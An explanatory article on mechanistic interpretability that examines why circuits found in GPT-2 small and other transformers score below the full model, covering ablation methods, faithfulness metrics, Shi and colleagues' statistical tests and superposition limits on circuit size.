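# Why small circuits perform worse than the full language model

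## Circuits, ablation and faithfulness scores

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that, according to the researchers who found it, carries out a particular task. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms that trained networks run. Most work on circuits in language models is on transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, and much of it is on GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019.

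*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) uses the name "circuit hypothesis" for the assumption behind this work, that language models implement their abilities through small subnetworks. One way to test a proposed circuit is to switch off the rest of the model and measure how well the circuit does the task. Circuits from trained models usually do worse than the full model. The circuit may be too small, the search may have missed a better one, or switching off the rest of the model may itself do damage. The size of the gap also depends partly on the scale the researchers chose to measure it.

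### A transformer as a graph

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a number called a logit for every token that might come next. A higher logit means a higher probability, and the difference between two tokens' logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

Inside a transformer, each token begins as a vector (a list of numbers), and every layer adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Attention heads read from the residual stream at one token's position and add to it at another's, so they move information along the text. Multilayer perceptrons, or MLP layers, read and add at a single position.

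Because the input to each part is a sum, we can treat each term as a separate connection. This gives a graph whose nodes are the attention heads and MLP layers, and whose edges each carry one node's output into a later node's input. Each node has an edge to every node in later layers, because whatever it adds to the residual stream remains part of their input.

GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve heads and one MLP layer, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in the model. Each earlier node connects to a head by three edges because a head has three inputs: a query and a key, which together determine which earlier tokens it draws on, and a value, which determines what it copies from them. Counting the token vectors as one more source, 31,320 edges end in heads, 1,014 in MLP layers and 157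 in the final logits.

A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that connects the input to the logits. Researchers sometimes divide the graph more finely, into single neurons or a separate copy of each head for every token position.

### Four tasks

Circuit researchers prefer narrow tasks with a fixed sentence pattern because they can then measure a model's performance with a single number, the task score. Four such tasks are common.

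The greater-than task comes from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). A typical prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and a sensible continuation is any two-digit number above 32. The task score is a probability difference, calculated as the total probability the model gives to years after 32 minus the total for years up to and including 32. It runs from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small averages about 0.82.

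Indirect object identification, or IOI, is the most studied of the four. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". The task score, called the logit difference, is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56, and it gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 means the right name is about 35 times as probable as the other name.

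Induction means repeating whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the same text. For example, after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", the next token should be "ley". *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) uses this example and studies induction in a transformer much smaller than GPT-2 small. The task score is the log-probability of the right token, which is never above zero.

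Researchers studied the docstring task in a four-layer transformer with attention heads but no MLP layers. A docstring is the note inside a Python function that describes its arguments, usually in the order the function lists them. In one prompt, the function takes the arguments `files`, `obj`, `state`, `size`, `shape` and `option`, and the docstring already has entries for `state` and `size`, so the model should write `shape` after the next `:param`. The task score is again a logit difference, here between the right argument name and the wrong one with the highest logit.

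Each prompt usually has a corrupted partner, a sentence of the same form without the information that determines the answer. In the greater-than task, the start year is changed to 1701, so nearly every end year is allowed. Wang and colleagues' corrupted IOI sentences contain three unrelated names, so no name is repeated and none is the obvious answer.

### Running a circuit on its own

A circuit picked out of the graph can't be run until the missing edges are replaced with values, because, as Shi and colleagues point out, each node is a function with a fixed set of inputs. For example, the input to the MLP in the eleventh layer of GPT-2 small is a sum of 143 terms. If a circuit keeps five of them, the other 138 need replacement values. Even leaving them out is a choice, since it sets them to zero.

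Ablating a value means replacing it with one that carries no information about the current input. There are three common ways to do this.

Zero ablation replaces the missing value with a zero vector. This is simple, but zero has no special meaning inside a trained network. Wang and colleagues note that later nodes may rely on a node's average output as a constant, and they found the results of zero ablation noisy.

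Mean ablation replaces a node's output with its average over a set of inputs. This removes information that differs between those inputs and keeps what they share. The IOI study averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each sentence pattern. A head that normally passes on "John" then still signals, roughly, that a name belongs here, but not which name.

Resample ablation takes the value from a run on a different, corrupted input. The experimenter runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores every node's output, then runs it on the clean prompt and substitutes the stored outputs along all edges outside the circuit. Write *z* for a node's output in the current run and *z′* for its stored output from the corrupted run. Each node then receives

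(sum of *z* over incoming edges in the circuit) + (sum of *z′* over incoming edges outside it).

This is the full model run on the clean prompt if the circuit contains every edge, and the full model run on the corrupted prompt if it contains none. For circuits in between, the values *z* are a mixture, because the nodes that produce them may have received partly corrupted inputs. In the greater-than task, most of the network runs as it would on a prompt where the war began in 1701, and only the circuit's edges carry information about the 32 in the clean prompt's 1732.

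All of this applies to nodes as well as edges. Ablating a node changes what every later node receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one of them receives.

Researchers have not settled on one ablation method. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation, while *MechRL* (2026), which trains a program to prune GPT-2 small's graph edge by edge, replaces the values on pruned edges with values from a corrupted run. The choice of method can change a circuit's score a lot, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) argues that it partly determines which task the circuit has to perform.

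### Putting a number on faithfulness

A circuit's faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task when the rest of the network is ablated. Let *s*(M) be the average task score of the full model, with nothing ablated, and *s*(C) the circuit's average score. The shortfall is *s*(M) − *s*(C).

The simplest faithfulness score is the ratio *s*(C) / *s*(M). If a circuit has a logit difference of 3.4 and the full model has 4.0, the circuit recovers 85%. This ratio treats a task score of zero as the baseline, but the model may still score above zero with every node ablated, for instance because the sentence pattern alone favours the right answer. The circuit should get no credit for that part of the score.

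Normalised faithfulness corrects for this. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use the form that has since become common:

F = (circuit − ablated) / (full − ablated)

Here "ablated" stands for the task score when everything is ablated. The fully ablated model gets 0 and the full model gets 1.

Suppose the full model scores 4.0 and the circuit 3.4, as before. If the fully ablated model scores 0, then F is 3.4 / 4.0, or 85%. If the fully ablated model scores 1.0, then F is 2.4 / 3.0, or 80%. The circuit is the same and so is its shortfall of 0.6; only the length of the scale has changed. The baseline can also lie below zero. A corrupted prompt might make the model favour the wrong answer as strongly as it had favoured the right one, which puts the baseline at −4.0 and F at 7.4 / 8.0, or 92.5%. (In a real experiment a different ablation would usually change the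 circuit's own score too, so the two effects come mixed together.)

Differences of this size matter in practice because 85% is a popular cut-off, which the invented circuit above would pass with one baseline and fail with another. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with 1–2% of GPT-2 small's edges that recovered at least 85% of the full model's performance. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent whether something is alive, takes the smallest circuit that reaches a faithfulness of 0.85.

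The plain ratio does not work for induction because the scores are log-probabilities, which are negative. If the full model scores −0.5 and the circuit scores −1.0, the ratio is 200% even though the circuit performs worse. Normalised faithfulness first subtracts the fully ablated score from both. If that score is −4.0, the result is 3.0 / 3.5, or about 86%.

The faithfulness score also depends on the order of averaging. Suppose the full model scores 4.0 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit scores 3.0 and 1.0. Dividing the circuit's average score by the model's gives 89%. Dividing the scores on each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to about 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that dividing first gives substantially higher figures for the same IOI circuit.

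Another approach compares the models' whole output instead of their task scores. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the full model gives token *t* the probability P(*t*) and the circuit gives it Q(*t*), the divergence is the sum over all tokens of P(*t*) × log(P(*t*) / Q(*t*)). It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so lower is better. Conmy and colleagues prefer it because it needs no list of right and wrong answers, and because a circuit cannot score well by doing the task more strongly than the full model does. *MechRL* rescales it so that a circuit with no edges gets 0 and a perfect match gets 1. The rescaled score resembles normalised faithfulness but measures something different.

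### Sufficiency, necessity, completeness and minimality

All these scores measure sufficiency, which is whether the circuit can do the task alone. Necessity is whether the full model fails when the circuit is ablated and everything else is left running. Hanna and colleagues tested both in the greater-than study. The task score stayed mostly intact when they gave the corrupted prompts to the nodes outside their circuit, and became negative when they gave them to the nodes inside it instead.

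Necessity and sufficiency don't imply each other. The token vectors at the start of the network are necessary for every task but not sufficient for any. For the opposite case, Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits in parallel, each sufficient to produce the answer. Neither circuit is necessary, because the other still produces the answer if one is removed.

That example led them to a stricter requirement, completeness, which in plain words means that the circuit contains all the nodes the model uses for the task. Formally, the circuit and the full model should stay similar when the same parts are removed from both. For every subset K of the circuit C, the difference

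|*s*(C without K) − *s*(M without K)|

should be small. In the imagined model, take one of the twin circuits as C and let K be all of it. Nothing remains of C, so it fails, while the full model still has the other twin and succeeds. The difference is large and C is incomplete, even though its faithfulness was perfect. Nobody can check every subset of a realistic circuit. Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit has 26 heads, which already allows about 67 million subsets, so they sampled: some at random, some by removing a whole class of similar heads, and some by a step-by-step search for the worst case.

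Marks and colleagues use "completeness" differently. They measure it as the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit, which should be near zero, so their measure tests necessity in the sense used here.

A circuit is minimal if it contains no superfluous nodes. For each node, Wang and colleagues check whether there is some set of other nodes that, once removed, makes the score depend on that node. Removing each node on its own is not enough, because nodes can cover for each other. If a circuit contains two groups of nodes that do the same job, removing one node from either group does not change the score. Once one group is removed, every node in the other is needed, so the pair counts as minimal.

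These definitions can give odd results. Niels and Iván, two researchers who wrote about them on the forum LessWrong, describe a toy model in which node A does the whole task and two other nodes always output +1 and −1, which cancel. Removing either of these two nodes makes the sum wrong, so each passes the minimality test, even though removing both changes nothing. The circuit made of A and the −1 node also counts as incomplete, and removing the −1 node makes it complete. The example is contrived, but it shows that a larger circuit can score lower than a smaller one inside it.

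### Doing the task and matching the model

Some nodes in real models make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that lower the logit of the same name that other heads promote. A circuit that leaves out these negative heads may score higher on the task than the full model, say 110% of the full model's score. Such a circuit may be a fine account of which parts help with the task, but it is an incomplete account of what GPT-2 small does.

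Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduce *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They argue that researchers use "faithfulness" both for how well a circuit performs and for how closely it matches the full model, and often choose nodes with one in mind but score the result by the other. *MIB* has a separate measure for each, both based on normalised faithfulness (F) at circuit sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve of F against circuit size, so a higher F is always better. The circuit-model distance is the area between that curve and the line F = 1, so F = 1.2 is penalised as much as F = 0.8. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report on an open competition between circuit-finding methods, adopts the benchmark's curve-based scoring.

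A circuit with F = 1 may still not behave like the full model. Suppose that on an IOI sentence the model gives "Mary" a probability of 70% and "John" 2%, while the circuit gives them 35% and 1% and spreads the rest over other words. The odds between the two names are 35 to 1 in both, so the logit differences are equal and F = 1. But the circuit gives the right answer only half the probability that the model does. The KL divergence between the two outputs is at least 0.27, whereas it would be zero if they matched.

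## How far circuits fall short of the model

GPT-2 small scores 81.7% on the greater-than task, measured as an average probability difference. The circuit that Hanna and colleagues found in it scores 72.7%, nine points lower. Some other circuits match the full model's task score, and some do no better than a model with everything ablated. These results come from different kinds of test, and some of the best-known figures show how often a circuit does worse but not by how much.

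### The greater-than circuit

Hanna and colleagues made 10,000 prompts by putting one of 120 nouns, such as "war" or "pilgrimage", and a random start year into the same sentence pattern. They left out years such as 1700 because GPT-2's tokenizer turns them into a single token. The token "17" is therefore never followed by "00" in ordinary text, so the model could not be expected to answer "00".

They found the circuit with path patching, a form of resample ablation that changes a node's output only along one chosen path. They took the replacement values from the same sentence with a start year ending in 01. For example, to test what the eleventh MLP layer adds directly to the logits, we replace its output on the edge to the logits, while the twelfth layer still receives the ordinary output. If the probability difference drops, that edge helps with the task.

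They worked backwards from the logits. The last four MLP layers and one head in the tenth layer had the largest direct effects. They then patched again, on the paths into those MLP layers, and found that the layers depend mostly on each other and on a handful of heads in the sixth to tenth layers.

In the resulting circuit, attention heads copy the start year to the end of the sentence, where MLP layers then raise the logits of the years after that year. Several layers contribute, both directly and through later layers. For example, patching the ninth MLP layer's direct path to the logits lowers performance by 14%, while patching its paths through the later MLP layers lowers it by 39%.

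Hanna and colleagues then tested the whole circuit at once by resample ablation, which gave the score of 72.7%. They reported this as 89.5% of the full model's score of 81.7%, although dividing the two scores gives 89.0%. Either way, the loss of 9 points is modest, less than half the standard deviation of the full model's score across sentences, which is 19.3 points.

The circuit did better than the model on another measure, cutoff sharpness, which is the probability of the year just after the start year minus the probability of the year just before it. For 1732, this is the probability of 33 minus the probability of 31. GPT-2 small averages 6.0% and the circuit 8%. The circuit therefore separates neighbouring years more clearly, even though it puts less probability on valid years overall, relative to invalid ones. Ablating the rest of the network lowered one score and raised the other, so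 whether the circuit falls short of the model depends on which score we use.

The test was also lenient in that the heads in the circuit kept their ordinary inputs, which were computed from the real sentence. In an appendix, Hanna and colleagues extend the circuit back to the token vectors, mainly through the first four MLP layers and three heads in the first layer. This fuller circuit scores 71.5%, with a cutoff sharpness of 10.5%. Restricting the early layers therefore lowered the score by only another 1.2 points, though the heads' queries still received inputs computed from the real sentence.

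The 89.5% figure is a plain ratio, and normalised faithfulness would probably be higher. A model that reads 1701 tends to assign more probability to years soon after 1701. Those years are wrong for most start years, so the fully ablated model probably scores below zero. If it scored −20%, for instance, the circuit's normalised faithfulness would be 92.7 / 101.7, or 91%.

The same circuit performed quite differently on related prompts. When Hanna and colleagues changed the wording to "started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17", the circuit recovered 98.8% of the full model's performance. It recovered 88.9% on prompts about a range of prices, but only 67.8% on a rising list of years ("1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17"). Path patching showed that GPT-2 small was using one more MLP layer and two more heads on the list, and adding those three nodes to the circuit raised the figure to 90.3%.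 In this case the circuit was too small because it lacked parts that the model uses for that prompt.

### How often a circuit loses

Shi and colleagues wanted a common standard for judging circuits, because one can't tell whether a faithfulness score is good from the score alone. They ran the same statistical tests on six circuits. Four came from trained models, and two came from Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights, so that researchers know exactly which parts perform the computation. One Tracr program reverses a short sequence, and the other calculates the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x.

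Their first test, for equivalence, compares the circuit's score with the full model's on each input. If the two are equally good at the task, each should come out ahead about half the time. Write Δ for the circuit's score minus the model's on one input. The test starts from the assumption that

|P(Δ > 0) − 1/2| < 0.1

which means that the circuit wins on between 40% and 60% of inputs. If the observed share of wins would have a probability below 5% under that assumption, the test rejects it and the circuit fails.

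All four circuits from trained models failed:

| Circuit | Network | Ablation | Share of inputs on which the circuit beats the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 2 layers of 8 heads, no MLP layers | zero | 0.03 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | resample | 0.07 |
| Docstring | 4 layers, no MLP layers | resample | 0.10 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | resample | 0.24 |

The table omits the Tracr circuits because their scores are identical to the full model's. The test can't handle this case. An exact copy of the model never beats it, so its share of wins is zero, which would normally be the worst possible result. Shi and colleagues therefore count these circuits as passing by design.

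In the appendix that reports these shares, Shi and colleagues describe every circuit except IOI as "much worse" than the model. They say this may be because circuits are "only a small proportion of the original model", but they did not test that explanation.

There is a problem with "much worse", too. The test counts how often the circuit loses and ignores the size of the loss. Suppose the full model scores 0.80 on each of ten prompts, and compare four invented circuits:

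| How the circuit does | Its scores | Wins | Average score | Share of the model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually slightly worse | 0.79 on nine prompts, 0.81 on one | 1 of 10 | 0.792 | 99% |
| Usually somewhat worse | 0.71 on nine prompts, 0.81 on one | 1 of 10 | 0.72 | 90% |
| Usually useless | 0 on nine prompts, 0.81 on one | 1 of 10 | 0.081 | 10% |
| Useless half the time | 0 on five prompts, 0.85 on five | 5 of 10 | 0.425 | 53% |

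The equivalence test gives the same result for every circuit that wins on one prompt in ten, whether the circuit keeps 99% of the score or 10%. Ten prompts are just enough to reject equivalence for these circuits (p = 0.048). The circuit that is useless half the time passes because it wins as often as it loses.

So a circuit can do worse than the full model on nine inputs out of ten and still keep about 90% of the score. In the greater-than task, one study found that the circuit keeps 89.5% of the score, while Shi and colleagues found that it does worse than the model on 93% of inputs. These results are compatible, but they describe different circuits, because Shi and colleagues tested a simplified version that Conmy and colleagues had made for their work on automatic circuit search. We can't tell from the 93% figure how much of the score that version keeps.

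The induction figure is also hard to compare with the others because Shi and colleagues used zero ablation for that circuit, as Conmy and colleagues had done to find it. Zero ablation can itself do damage, so the 0.03 may partly reflect how the rest of the network was switched off. Shi and colleagues also warn that results for these circuits change with the experimental set-up.

A circuit can often score lower than the full model and still give the same answer. In a more recent test, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*) ran the published IOI circuit on 100 new prompts, using resample ablation with three different sources of replacement values for each prompt. The circuit gave the same answer as the full model 99% of the time, although in Shi and colleagues' test the full model had the higher score on about three quarters of IOI inputs. The score can fall without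 changing the answer. If the logit difference drops from 3.6 to 3.0, for example, "Mary" still scores well above "John". Agreement on answers is therefore the less sensitive measure, and it would miss a circuit that consistently gave the right name with much less confidence.

### What the model can do without the circuit

A circuit may fall short because part of the task happens outside it. Shi and colleagues look for signs of this with their second test, for independence. They ablate the circuit, leave the rest of the model running and record the task score on each input. If the circuit performs the whole task, these scores should be statistically independent of the full model's scores on the same inputs.

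The test measures the relationship with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which can detect any form of dependence, not only a straight-line trend. To check whether the value is larger than expected by chance, the test shuffles the full model's scores among the inputs many times and recalculates the criterion each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a larger value than the real pairing. A circuit passes if the p-value is above 0.05.

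The induction circuit passed with a p-value of 0.669, and the Tracr circuits passed with 1.000. The IOI and docstring circuits both failed with 0.01, and the greater-than circuit failed with a value that rounds to 0.000.

The failures are consistent with those three circuits leaving out something relevant to the task, but they don't prove it. Two scores can be related because both depend on how hard the prompt is. For example, a greater-than prompt that starts in 1790 has only nine valid two-digit answers. If the rest of the network did not use the start year and always gave the same distribution over years, it would do badly on that prompt and well on one that starts in 1705. If the full model's score also varied with the start year, the two sets of scores would be related even though the rest of the network had no information about the answer.

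A pass is also weak evidence, because it only means that the test found no relationship. Shi and colleagues did not study how often their test misses a relationship that exists, and the induction data has only 40 sequences of 300 tokens. Still, the induction result is hard to explain if the shortfall comes from missing parts, because the induction circuit shows the least sign of leaving any of the task to the rest of the model, yet it performs worse than the full model more often than the other circuits do.

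Shi and colleagues also ran a milder test, which they call partial necessity. It checks whether ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating a random circuit of the same size. For all four circuits, it did significantly more damage when the random circuits were drawn from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, the induction, IOI and greater-than circuits still passed, but the docstring circuit did not.

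When they then made the random circuits larger, they found that ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating the circuit alone for IOI and greater-than, though only with resample ablation and not with zero ablation. In Hanna and colleagues' necessity test, ablating the greater-than circuit lowered the probability difference to −36.6%. A partly corrupted network can evidently perform worse than a fully corrupted one. Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

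### Edges that the circuits do not need

The third strict test, for minimality, checks whether every edge in a circuit matters, as we would expect if circuits did worse only because they are small.

Removing any edge changes the score a little, so Shi and colleagues needed a threshold below which an edge counts as superfluous. They set it using edges that are presumably irrelevant. They added a random path from the token vectors to the logits to the circuit, then removed one of the new edges and measured the average absolute change in the task score. They did this for 10,000 random edges in the IOI and greater-than tasks and 1,000 in the others. An edge of the original circuit matters if removing it changes the score more than removing at least 90% of these random edges does.

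The test's null hypothesis is that each edge matters, and the threshold for rejecting it is stricter when more edges are checked. A single superfluous edge is enough for a circuit to fail, which is a demanding standard for a circuit with hundreds of edges. The IOI and greater-than circuits failed, while the induction and Tracr circuits passed.

Shi and colleagues give conflicting results on whether the docstring circuit is minimal. They list it as minimal in the main text and the results table, but in the appendix they write that only the induction and Tracr circuits pass, and that fewer than half of the docstring edges differ significantly from the random ones. In the main text, they also report that a few docstring edges can be removed without affecting faithfulness, which they attribute to the random edges having almost no effect. The appendix gives more detail about individual edges,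 but the paper doesn't resolve the conflict, so we should treat docstring's result as unknown.

Shi and colleagues tested how many edges were superfluous by removing them one after another, starting with those that mattered least, and measuring faithfulness as they went. The greater-than circuit remained just as faithful after losing about half its edges, and the IOI circuit after losing about 20%. The IOI circuit's faithfulness did not fall steadily and sometimes improved as they removed more edges, which they link to GPT-2 small's negative heads.

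A greater-than circuit half as large is equally faithful, so the number of edges alone doesn't determine how well a circuit performs. This counts against the simplest form of the guess about size. But a circuit can contain many unnecessary edges and still lack a few necessary ones. Pruning experiments only remove edges, so they can't show whether adding the right ones would close the gap with the full model.

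Researchers often examine many candidate circuits and revise them as results come in, which makes a score from a fixed sample less trustworthy than it looks. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) proposes error bounds that stay valid however often researchers check interim results.

### Comparison with random circuits

Shi and colleagues' remaining test, for sufficiency, gives the strongest evidence against a simple effect of size. It compares the circuit with random circuits that can be much larger. For each size, they built 100 random circuits, adding random paths from the token vectors to the logits until each circuit had the required number of edges. They measured how far each circuit's task score was from the full model's.

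The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, or about 29,000 edges in GPT-2 small. Geng and colleagues count 963 edges in the published IOI circuit and 235 in the greater-than circuit. If their count uses the same kind of graph, these are roughly 3% and 0.7% of the model's edges.

Such a large random circuit can do worse because it lacks some of the important edges. If it leaves out a tenth of the model's edges at random, it will usually miss about a tenth of the important ones, which would be 23 or 24 of the 235 edges in a greater-than circuit. Losing those hurts performance more than losing the 32,000 or so edges outside the circuit. Having the right edges therefore matters much more than size, and the guess about small circuits holds only in a narrower form, that a circuit may lack particular edges the full model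 relies on.

The docstring and induction circuits beat random circuits that contain 30% of their models' edges, but this doesn't make them worse than the IOI and greater-than circuits. A random circuit that happens to contain the whole published circuit should be about as faithful, and this is far more likely when the published circuit has few edges. Geng and colleagues count only 24 edges in the docstring circuit. If we keep each edge of the model with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, the chance of keeping all 24 is about 8%. For 235 edges, it is about 2 in 100 billion. Shi and colleagues sample random paths rather than independent edges, so the real chances differ, but the contrast is so large that circuits for different tasks can't be ranked by the size of the random circuits they beat.

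They used the same idea to judge the circuits. If a circuit is the part of the model that does the task, random circuits should match it about as often as they contain it. By this comparison, the induction circuit came closer to the ideal than the docstring circuit.

Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, applied the random-circuit test to circuits found with their own method. For IOI and greater-than, their circuits were more faithful than 80% of random circuits with up to about 60% of the model's nodes. For docstring, this held up to about 80% of the nodes. They drew only ten random circuits for each comparison, so these figures are rough.

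More surprisingly, as they added heads in order of importance, their circuits reached a normalised faithfulness of 1 on all three tasks while many heads were still ablated. A small circuit can therefore match the full model's average task score. However, their circuits consisted only of attention heads, and all the MLP layers kept running. This is a large advantage on the greater-than task, because Hanna and colleagues found that the MLP layers compare the years. A circuit can also reach a faithfulness of 1 by leaving out both nodes that help and nodes that hurt, if their effects cancel.

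Testing a circuit with more of the network than it contains can hide a very large shortfall. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. The task was to copy a sequence of tokens, much as in induction. They ran each circuit once with only the edges the search had selected, and once with every outgoing edge of any node that had at least one selected edge. Including the extra edges raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit that seems to match the model when we keep whole nodes may therefore fail almost completely when we keep only the selected edges.

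Circuits can also recover none of the model's performance. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports IOI circuits in GPT-2 that contain 5% of the model's edges, selected by a fast method that estimates each edge's importance. Their faithfulness ranged from −0.85 to 0.40 on the type of sentence that the researchers had used to find them. It was 0.07 for ordinary sentences with two people, close to what we would expect with everything ablated. In GPT-2 small, 5% is about 1,600 edges, more than the 963 in the published circuit that gives the same answer as the model 99% of the time.

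## Whether circuits are simply too small

Shi and colleagues suggested that circuits do worse than the full model because they are only a small part of it. How small they are depends on whether we count edges or weights. For the greater-than task, ACDC, Conmy and colleagues' search program, kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, or 0.2%. All 68 belong to the circuit that Hanna and colleagues had found by hand. But the nodes of that hand-found circuit hold about a quarter of the model's weights.

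### Edges, nodes and parameters

The circuit found by hand has four MLP layers and about eight attention heads. We calculated their share of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) ourselves from GPT-2 small's dimensions.

The residual stream has 768 dimensions. Each head has four weight matrices of 768 × 64, for its query, key, value and output, which makes 196,608 parameters. Each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons and two matrices of 768 × 3,072, which makes 4,718,592 parameters, as many as 24 heads. The totals are:

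- Circuit: 4 × 4,718,592 + 8 × 196,608 = 20,447,232
- Full model: 12 × 4,718,592 + 144 × 196,608 = 84,934,656

The circuit's share is 24%. This ignores the table of token vectors, which has another 39 million parameters, and small terms such as biases.

| What we count | Greater-than circuit | GPT-2 small | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges, ACDC's circuit | 68 | about 32,000 | 0.2% |
| Edges, hand-found circuit | 235 | 32,491 | 0.7% |
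| Nodes, hand-found circuit | 12 | 156 | 8% |
| Parameters in those nodes | 20.4 million | 84.9 million | 24% |

A circuit's share of the model's edges differs from its share of the weights because each node in the circuit keeps all its weights, however few edges connect it to the rest. GPT-2 small has about 208 edges per node, so a circuit can drop nearly all the edges and still keep a good part of the weights.

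By the same arithmetic, the fuller version of the circuit holds 47% of the parameters. It goes back to the token vectors and has four more MLP layers and three more heads. The version with fewer components used more of the network in its test, because all the early layers ran normally.

These parameter shares are upper limits, since the task may need only some of the 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. Still, we can fairly call the circuit a small part of the model only if we count edges, because that description is doubtful if we count weights.

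### Why one task should need only a small share

GPT-2 small uses the same 85 million parameters for every kind of text, and sentences about how long a war lasted are a tiny fraction of that text. Thousands of tasks could not each have a quarter of the model to themselves, so either each task uses a very small part of the model or tasks share parts.

According to the theory of superposition, a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference, which stays small as long as few features are active at once.

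*Circuits in Superposition*, a 2024 post from the research organisation Apollo Research, extends this idea from features to whole circuits. It describes a way to pack T small networks of n parameters each into one large network, provided that only k of them are active on any one input. Apart from logarithmic factors, the large network needs

N ≈ k × T × n

parameters. Suppose there are 1,000 small networks with 10,000 parameters each, and five are active at a time. The large network then needs about 50 million parameters, and each small network amounts to 0.02% of it. The post argues that no other method could do much better, because it takes a minimum number of bits to specify each task's computation and the large network has to hold them all.

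Some of the mathematics was wrong, because in a network with several layers the noise would have grown too much from one layer to the next. A 2025 sequel, *Circuits in Superposition 2*, changes the construction and reaches a similar limit. It packs T networks, each d neurons wide, into a network D neurons wide, with z of them active at a time. On average, the noise relative to the signal is roughly

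√(z × T × d² / D²)

and has to stay well below 1. The number of weights in a layer grows with the square of its width, so d²/D² is one small network's size as a share of the large one. The more tasks the large network performs, the smaller each share must be.

This limit applies to computing, which is harder than storing. The number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, while the number of circuits it can run grows only with the square of the width.

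Real networks may not work this way. The construction assumes that inactive circuits ignore small disturbances and that different circuits have unrelated weights, and we don't know whether ordinary text uses few enough circuits at once. *Rotations in Superposition* tests the framework on a network with hand-set weights and finds that a network of width D can hold T circuits of width d when T × (d/D)² is below 0.004. Superposition also requires T × d to be larger than D, since otherwise every circuit could have its own neurons. Together, these conditions require the large network to be more than 250 times as wide as each circuit. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, which would limit the circuits to a width of 12.

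Other constructions give different limits. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) add layers that correct errors, so that a network of width d can emulate logical circuits of width about d^1.5. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a network of width 10,000 could emulate a circuit of width one million. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) proves lower bounds on the number of neurons required for a given number of features. However, *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of dense circuits in a toy model, notes that such constructions generally rely on nearly all weights being zero or negligible. Trained networks don't necessarily meet this condition.

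All this explains why a circuit should be small, but not why it should do worse on its own. In *Circuits in Superposition 2*, most of the noise comes from active circuits that spill over into inactive ones, which then pass the disturbance back in the next layer. Switching off the inactive circuits would remove that noise. If real models worked like this, a correctly identified circuit should do at least as well alone as it does inside the full model.

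The theory suggests how an incomplete circuit could perform worse than the full model. The construction represents each neuron of a small network by several neurons in the large one and averages over them to reduce interference. A researcher who found only half of these copies and set the others to zero would lose half the signal, even though each copy contributes little on its own.

Real tasks also share parts of the model, whereas the theory mostly deals with unrelated tasks. Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, looked for the smallest circuits that recover at least 80% of a model's behaviour on several tasks involving gender. In Llama-3.1-8B, circuits for different tasks overlapped heavily. The circuit for sentences such as "The nurse identifies as", where the expected answer depends on a stereotype, fully recovered the model's behaviour on sentences such as "She identifies as". On average,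 circuits for predicting a person's gender recovered about 77% of the model's behaviour on each other's prompts and 73% on prompts that called for a pronoun. Because tasks can share parts, their circuits' shares of the model can add up to far more than 100%.

### What each extra edge adds

If circuits perform worse than the full model because they are too small, adding edges should close the gap. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) tests this with circuits of up to 32,491 edges, which is all of GPT-2 small.

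Elimadi trained seven copies of GPT-2 small further, each on a billion tokens of web text. One was trained in the ordinary way as a control, and six with adversarial training. In adversarial training, a ten-step search looks for small changes to the token vectors that hurt the model's predictions, and the model learns to predict well despite them. The six runs differed in how large these changes could be and how much weight they had in training. All seven models still gave the right name the higher logit on at least 99.4% of IOI prompts.

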